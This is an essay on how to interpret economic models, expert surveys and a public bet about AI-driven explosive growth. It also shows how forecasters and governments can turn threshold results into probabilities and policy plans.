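Manski writes that scientists reward strong new findings and the public rewards simple answers. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. "Ranges are for cattle," Johnson replied. "Give me a number." When Manski presented his early work on ranges in 1988, another econometrician told him, "The client needs a point." Hayek similarly complained that the press gave enormous publicity to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the exhaustion of resources, and ignored the experts who criticized it.

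None of this shows that any particular author was seeking attention, and some authors attach the disclaimer more carefully than others. Davidson and colleagues put the six-year figure in their abstract but their frankest caveats only in their column. Korinek and colleagues were more careful, but reporters still presented their largest scenario as a forecast, so a prominent disclaimer is not enough to prevent this.

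McCloskey offers the better defense of these numbers, which is that readers need to know how large an effect is. Without a simulation, nobody would have noticed that an economy below Davidson and colleagues' threshold could double every year. Simulations also expose assumptions that are easy to miss in the equations. Few readers of GATE's equations would guess that they imply $25 trillion of investment in the first year.

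McCloskey, though, asks for simulation "disciplined by the world's facts", a higher standard than most of these papers meet. That standard also makes it hard to keep a simulation's lesson while discarding its numbers. The finding that growth accelerates well before full automation, which Potlogea and Ho call qualitative, is about magnitudes and comes from the same run as the 23 percent figure they reject.

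The charge is therefore a fair criticism of how some authors present their simulations, but not of running them. Manski and Nagin reported what their data implied under each assumption. A paper could report the six-year singularity the same way in one sentence, which would attract less attention but be much harder to misquote: the singularity arrives in six years on recent trends, in twelve if every starting growth rate is half as high, and never if human tasks remain scarce and software returns are 0.8.

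Manski (2019), in *The lure of incredible certitude*, considers three arguments for publishing a single number even when it is uncertain: people cannot cope with uncertainty, one number makes decisions simpler, and it helps people coordinate. He finds these arguments persuasive only in limited contexts. Many people handle probabilities reasonably well, and a simple decision based on a wrong number can be a bad one.

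### Which results hold in more than one model

The most widely shared result is that growth keeps accelerating only if feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Trammell and Korinek, Davidson and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, and Jones and Tonetti all derive some version of it. The basic claim also stayed the same between drafts of *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The January draft emphasized spillovers between fields of research, while the later abstract gives equal weight to higher output funding more research.

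The effect of weak links is almost as general. If tasks substitute poorly for one another, automating a fixed share of them can raise output only by a limited amount. This holds in Aghion and colleagues' model, in Jones and Tonetti's, in GATE, and in Davidson and colleagues' model once the elasticity is below one. Automation also raises output in nearly all the models, but its effect on growth is less consistent and could be negative in some of those that Trammell and Korinek review.

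This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent papers would be. Most of the models use the same description of tasks and the same kind of equation for research, and several have authors in common. If research by AI does not follow that equation, the models that use it could all be wrong.

Other qualitative results hold only in one model or under one calibration. The 13 percent threshold requires an elasticity of one and very high returns to chip research. Capital's share of income rises for decades before the take-off in Nordhaus's model, but it can stay flat when there are weak links. In GATE, fast growth long before full automation depends on enormous investment. Jones and Tonetti's decades of slow acceleration depend on automation continuing at its past pace.

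A numerical forecast deserves more trust than a qualitative result about the growth regime when the change is small, the horizon is short and someone has measured the inputs. Jones and Tonetti's forecast for 2040 is an example, but only as long as AI continues past patterns. A limit on the size of an effect can deserve even more trust. For example, if we know only that the elasticity is between 0.25 and 0.75, we can still estimate that unlimited free software would raise American output by between 0.7 and 6 percent, before counting any help it gives to research or further automation. That elasticity range doesn't tell us whether growth will ever become hyperbolic, because that depends on whether machines eventually do the last tasks.

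## How forecasters and policymakers can use each kind of result

A threshold condition has no date, but a forecaster can still build a dated forecast from one by splitting the question in two. How likely is the economy to meet the condition by a given year, and how likely is fast growth by then if it does? The answers combine as

P(fast growth) = P(met) × P(fast growth if met) + P(not met) × P(fast growth if not met)

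Suppose a forecaster sees a 40 percent chance that AI crosses Davidson and colleagues' threshold by the end of 2033. The forecaster puts the chance that growth exceeds 15 percent in at least one year by then at 25 percent if AI crosses the threshold and 1 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance of such growth is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.01, or about 11 percent. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how a person can think the threshold is within reach and still consider fast growth unlikely by 2033.

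The 25 percent figure doesn't show when the economy crosses, which matters because an economy that crosses in 2032 has little time left to accelerate. The next table splits the same forecast by crossing date.

| Economy crosses the threshold | Chance | Chance of fast growth by the end of 2033 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 2029–30 | 15% | 25% | 3.8% |
| 2031–33 | 15% | 8% | 1.2% |
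| Not by 2033 | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **about 11%** |

Simulations are most useful for the third column. In Davidson and colleagues' simulations, the singularity comes 16 years after a jump to 15 percent automation in every sector, but within six years of a jump to full automation of software research. Even a forecaster who believes neither number can conclude that how the economy crosses the threshold matters as much as when. The simulations also show why the fourth row shouldn't be zero, since an economy just below the threshold can still end up growing very fast. Raising that row from 1 percent to 5 percent would bring the total to 13 percent.

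Forecasters can use comparative statics to decide which entry to revise when news arrives, and in which direction. For example, evidence that returns to chip research are below 5 would raise the threshold, so it should lower the estimated chance of crossing it. A point forecast is useful mainly because it can be checked against what happens. Actual investment fell far short of the model's in GATE, so anyone who had relied on GATE for the third column should have lowered their estimate there.

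Splitting a forecast into the chance of crossing the threshold and the chance of fast growth afterwards exposes disagreements that the overall probability hides, though it doesn't make the forecast accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives about 20 percent to the crossing and 50 percent to fast growth afterwards, while another gives 80 percent and 12.5 percent. Both arrive at about 10 percent overall. If the economy then crossed the threshold early, the first forecaster would go up to 50 percent, while the second might hardly move.

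### What experts expect if AI advances quickly

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people for both halves of such a forecast. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and published it. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent eight hours on the questions on average.

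Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

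On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. They then forecast American growth overall and under each scenario. The table gives their median forecasts for two five-year periods.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
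| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' answers are consistent with one another. Their medians for 2025–29 are 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. Weighting these by the probabilities of the three scenarios gives 2.5 percent.

The most striking figure is the 3.5 percent growth forecast, which is below the 1951–73 average even though it describes an economy some fifteen years after machines have overtaken people at most tasks. Weak links alone would hardly explain such low growth, because with an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks can make the workforce equivalent to one up to 100 times its original size. The economists must therefore expect firms to be very slow to use AI's capabilities, and slow adoption is the reason they gave most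 often. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned aging, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

The economists were not confident in their growth forecasts. Under rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent.

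Karger and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of the total variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030 reflects each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounts for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3 percent. By contrast, Cunningham had concluded from published forecasts that people disagree about the AI, not the economics.

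Both may be right about the people they studied. The typical economist in the survey expects rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth, so raising the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 24 percent adds 0.1 points to the overall forecast. For someone who expects 15 percent growth under rapid progress, the same revision adds more than one point. The pace of AI progress has little effect on this panel's forecasts because most members think AI has little effect on growth.

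The method also has limits. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so disagreement between those two counts as disagreement about economics. That can't explain much of the 16.1 percent, because the two medians are only 0.6 points apart. They also capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in explosive growth, because an expectation of 11 percent then looks the same as one of 30 percent. Only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted finished the survey. The survey pages also displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled answers towards it.

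Still, the result shows that growth models need to explain how AI capabilities translate into economic output. So far they do this poorly. Jones and Tonetti's two runs give growth of 2.2 and 9.6 percent in 2040, and the survey's economists relied mostly on historical analogies. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different beliefs. If so, better data on AI capabilities won't resolve their disagreement quickly.

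### Five assumptions and a bet

Economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas try to fill the gap with a list. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They also accept that an ordinary textbook growth model, with innocent-looking parameters, can turn it into an explosion of output. They doubt that the real economy will meet the conditions, and name five that must all hold:

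1. AI automates the whole economy quickly.
2. Spending stays high on the things AI automates, instead of shifting to messy jobs, human relationships, scarce physical inputs or anything else machines can't fully provide.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology itself grows explosively.

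The two skeptics effectively make a forecast, although they write that "we are not making a forecast". They call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. That baseline is higher than the surveyed economists' median under rapid progress, so the two are optimistic by the standards of their profession.

Their advice on method is useful whatever one thinks of the list. They suggest first asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. A country needs to grow only 4.7 percent a year to become twice as rich in that time, even though doubling sounds like a great deal.

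A list of five necessary conditions makes fast growth look improbable almost automatically, so it matters how the conditions are related. Suppose each has a 70 percent chance taken alone. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. If each success makes the next more likely, so that every later condition has an 85 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five rises to 37 percent. If each success instead makes the next less likely, and that 85 percent becomes 60 percent, the chance of all five falls to 9 percent.

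Meeting one condition can make others more or less likely. AI that can do most jobs can probably do research too, so the first condition makes the fifth more likely. It also makes the second more likely, because spending has fewer unautomated tasks to shift toward. But fast automation could put many people out of work, which makes it harder to find buyers, and more capable AI can do more damage in cyberattacks. Nobody has estimated these links, so it would be a mistake to guess the probability of each condition separately and multiply the five together.

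The five conditions are not all necessary either. Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers of explosive growth: AI workers restore increasing returns to scale, the number of AI workers grows very quickly, and a burst of automation raises output sharply in a short time. Neither their model with a growing AI workforce nor Anthropic's extreme scenario requires the fifth condition. Anthropic's scenario also requires only part of the first, because it automates only cognitive work. The fourth condition is too strict as worded, since an economy can lose some value to cyberattacks and still grow fast. If the conditions are independent, dropping one raises their combined chance from 17 to 24 percent.

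This weakens the claim that all five conditions must hold, but not necessarily the conclusion. The second and third are hard to do without in any model, and slow adoption alone could prevent double-digit growth.

Moll has bet $40,000 on that conclusion. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the philosopher William MacAskill, Moll and three others agreed in August. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Because the comparison is with a peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The bettors will count only humans in the population, even if official statistics start to include AI systems.

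The fast-growth side staked a total of $60,000 against $240,000, or 4 to 1, so it breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent. That is a break-even point, not anyone's estimate. The forecaster who puts the chance at 11 percent should side with Moll against fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* would also side with Moll. If the chance of crossing the threshold stays at 40 percent, the forecaster would have to raise the chance of fast growth after crossing from 25 percent to about 49 percent to switch sides.

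The break-even point also assumes that a dollar is worth the same whether or not growth is fast. In a country whose output had just jumped by 15 percent, most people would be richer and an extra dollar might matter less. If it mattered half as much, the break-even probability of fast growth would rise to 33 percent.

Unlike a threshold condition, the bet has a date by which one side will have lost. But a win for Moll, with growth staying below 15 percent through 2033, would settle little about the theory. If one forecaster gives that outcome a 95 percent chance and another gives it 80 percent, it would favor the first only slightly. It would also reveal little about the 2040s. A win for MacAskill would be much more informative, because the second forecaster gave it a 20 percent chance, four times the first forecaster's 5 percent.

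### Measuring the speed of automation

Forecasters can revise the first half of the calculation, the chance of crossing, well before 2033. The obvious quantity to follow is how much AI research is done by machines, because Davidson and colleagues' feedback loop is likely to move fastest there. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) restates the condition for such a loop in terms of growth rates that outsiders can estimate today.

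Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, considers a narrower event than fast economic growth: AI progress that keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. Two things must improve. "Efficiency" is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks that AI can already do. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency without capability runs into weak links. Capability without efficiency spreads the same computing over more tasks and adds no researchers. The two conditions are

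growth of efficiency / growth of research input > 1

shrinkage of the human-only share of tasks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research input] > 1

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The second has the same form as Davidson and colleagues' requirement that automation keep pace when human tasks are bottlenecks.

Nobody outside the companies can observe the human-only share, so Tadepalli infers how fast it shrinks. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for AI to complete it in half of its attempts. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli fits a curve to the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks and calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. He attributes 46 percent of this growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to better software and excludes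 the rest, which came from more computing.

| Condition | Actual rate | Rate needed | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 92% | 86% | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 116% | 34% | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

(The rates are per year and compound continuously, so 92 percent means multiplying by about 2.5.)

Both central estimates meet their conditions, though the one for efficiency only barely does. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges that cover the published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 draws. He warns that this share "is not the probability" of such an explosion, since the ranges describe scattered and mostly historical data. Putting 0.49 into the formula at the start of this section would treat the share as a probability and confuse an acceleration in software with one in GDP.

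The more useful finding is that efficiency growth is the input most worth measuring better. Learning its true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

AI companies have begun to publish figures, but each reports different statistics, and Tadepalli considers it unclear whether these matter most for forecasting an explosion. In July, for example, OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of research computing that runs AI coding tools. That share measures how much researchers use the tools but doesn't show how much of the research the tools complete.

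A success rate would be closer to an automation share, but it still isn't one, so comparing it with the 13 percent threshold would be a mistake. If AI agents completed half of the tasks researchers gave them, those tasks might still be a small part of the research process, and the work researchers kept for themselves might limit how fast research moves.

Spending on AI is closer to what the threshold condition requires, because Davidson and colleagues' model weights tasks by spending. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher costs $4,000 per working day and uses $1,000 of AI. AI would then make up 20 percent of the $5,000 total. But heavy spending on AI doesn't guarantee useful results.

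The best measure would be a full list of research tasks, each weighted by the time or money it takes and rated by how automated it is. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has built such a list, with 378 categories weighted by staff time, but has published only totals. If Anthropic released the ratings for each category every few months, outsiders could see whether the hardest tasks were becoming more automated.

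Even perfect data from the laboratories would leave out most of what separates a software boom from an economic boom. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the gap between growth forecasts to three testable questions: whether AI's odd mix of strengths and failures is temporary, whether institutions will hold back its use, and whether AI can automate innovation. Research automation is relevant to the first and third questions but hardly to the second. Tadepalli's model also omits the computing power that experiments need.

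Forecasters also can't use tests of AI capabilities to predict how saving will respond to automation. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, in which that response determines whether annual growth is 11.7% or 2.2%.

National statistics include all of these effects but may reflect them late. In June, Clark (2026) observed in *Import AI 459* that the vast majority of economic data showed nothing especially unusual, and that everyone working in AI found this impossible to reconcile with the technology. A forecaster should follow both national statistics and data on automation in the laboratories, and expect them to disagree for some time. Rising automation in the laboratories should raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance of crossing the threshold.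 Continued normal growth elsewhere should lower the estimated chance that crossing it leads quickly to fast growth.

### What official forecasters assumed

Budget offices and central banks mostly published single baselines close to past growth. Karger and colleagues compared nine government and private forecasts of American growth for 2025–29, mostly made in 2025 and early 2026. Eight, including those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and the International Monetary Fund, were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, while the White House budget office forecast 2.8 percent. White House forecasts normally assume that the president's policies take effect, so its higher figure need not reflect a view about AI.

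The two forecasts that reach the late 2040s are lower, at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The CBO expects TFP growth to rise slowly, from about 0.8 percent a year in the late 2020s to 1.1 percent in the late 2040s, which does not suggest a new growth regime.

By late 2026, AI had a larger place in official accounts of the economy, though mainly as spending. Stan (2026), in *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*, reports that IMF head Kristalina Georgieva credited AI investment with supporting world growth and said Asian hardware makers were gaining most. This effect differs from the one in growth models, because building data centers raises demand during construction whether or not the AI they run ever raises productivity.

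A baseline near 2 percent is defensible as the most likely outcome, and an 11 percent chance of fast growth barely moves the median. But a government that plans only for the baseline will be unprepared if fast growth occurs.

### Three ways to plan

A small example illustrates the choice. Suppose there is an 89 percent chance of ordinary growth and an 11 percent chance of fast growth with heavy job losses. A government can do nothing, start a modest program of retraining and insurance, start a large program of income support, or start the modest program only if an alarm sounds. The alarm sounds in 80 percent of fast-growth futures and, falsely, in 10 percent of ordinary ones. The costs below are invented and given as percentages of GDP.

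| Policy | Cost, ordinary growth | Cost, fast growth | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Modest program now | 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Large program now | 5 | 2 | 4.7 | 5 |
| Modest program after an alarm | 0.1 | 6 | 0.7 | 4 |

(Acting after an alarm costs 5 in the fast future, because help arrives late, and 10 if the alarm fails. "Regret" is the extra cost compared with the best policy for that future.)

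Each approach leads to a different row of the table. A government that plans on the central forecast does nothing. One that wants an acceptable result in every scenario starts the modest program now, because the regret from that choice never exceeds 2. One that minimizes expected cost waits for the alarm.

Planning on a central forecast is simple and lets everyone in government work from the same numbers. Small errors do little harm. If growth is 2.0 percent a year instead of the forecast 2.5, output is about 5 percent lower after ten years. A central forecast fails when the possible futures are far apart. If growth has an 89 percent chance of being 2 percent and an 11 percent chance of being 15, the average is 3.4 percent, which describes neither future.

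Forecasts of GDP growth alone are also not enough to plan a budget. The economists' forecasts in the survey imply that GDP in 2050 would be 25 percent larger under rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast. But they expect labor's share of income to be 45 percent in that scenario instead of 50, so labor income would be only about 13 percent larger. A finance ministry that relied on payroll taxes would overestimate its revenue if it planned from GDP alone. Karger and colleagues warn that policymakers "cannot simply plan for the median outcome", partly because the economists see a real chance of a very large fall in the share of adults who work.

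**Measures that do tolerably in every scenario** don't require agreement on probabilities, which is a big advantage when informed people can take opposite sides of a bet at 20 percent. Of the six policies in the survey, the one closest to this standard is a retraining program that would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years. The median economist expects it to add 0.1 points to growth and 0.5 points to labor force participation by 2030, and about twice as much under rapid progress. About 72 percent of the economists support it. They are much less supportive of a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, which they expect to lower participation by 2 points in either case.

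The drawback is that a government pays for insurance it will probably not need. In the example, the modest program is wasted in 89 percent of futures. It may also be too small for the futures that worry people most, and several economists in the survey doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid automation. The method's recommendation also depends on which scenarios it includes. If the cost of the modest program under fast growth were 12 instead of 4, its largest regret would rise to 10 and the large program would look best. An official could therefore justify almost any policy by adding an extreme enough scenario.

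Under **rules triggered by an indicator**, governments spend only when there is evidence of need. American unemployment insurance works partly this way, since benefits can last longer in states where unemployment passes a set level. Without a rule, governments would probably still react, but later. Many of the survey's respondents thought rapid AI progress would make large safety-net programs more likely, and some thought nothing would happen until AI had caused more disruption.

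An alarm for fast growth can be unreliable even if it is usually right both when growth is fast and when it is ordinary. In the example, half of all alarms would be false because ordinary growth is much more likely to begin with. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 to 2 percent would make about five in six alarms genuine. Such alarms are a better basis for cheap, reversible measures than for expensive, permanent ones. Once the chance of fast growth passes about 31 percent, starting the modest program immediately costs less than waiting.

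The right indicator depends on the policy. Income support should follow employment or wages, which respond late but measure the harm directly. Preparations that take years, such as changing the tax base, need an earlier signal like the automation of AI research, and policymakers have to accept more false alarms. Companies produce much of that earlier data. If a high figure triggered regulation, they would have a reason to classify tasks in ways that kept it low, so such a rule would need outside auditors.

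Tadepalli's proposal for governments that want to slow AI shows how hard it is to write a threshold into a rule. In his model, holding the efficiency ratio at or below 1 prevents a software explosion however fast capability improves. At his central estimate of 1.07, a government would have to reduce the ratio by about 6 percent. At the top of his 95 percent range, it would have to reduce the ratio by 60 percent, and at the bottom it would not have to do anything.
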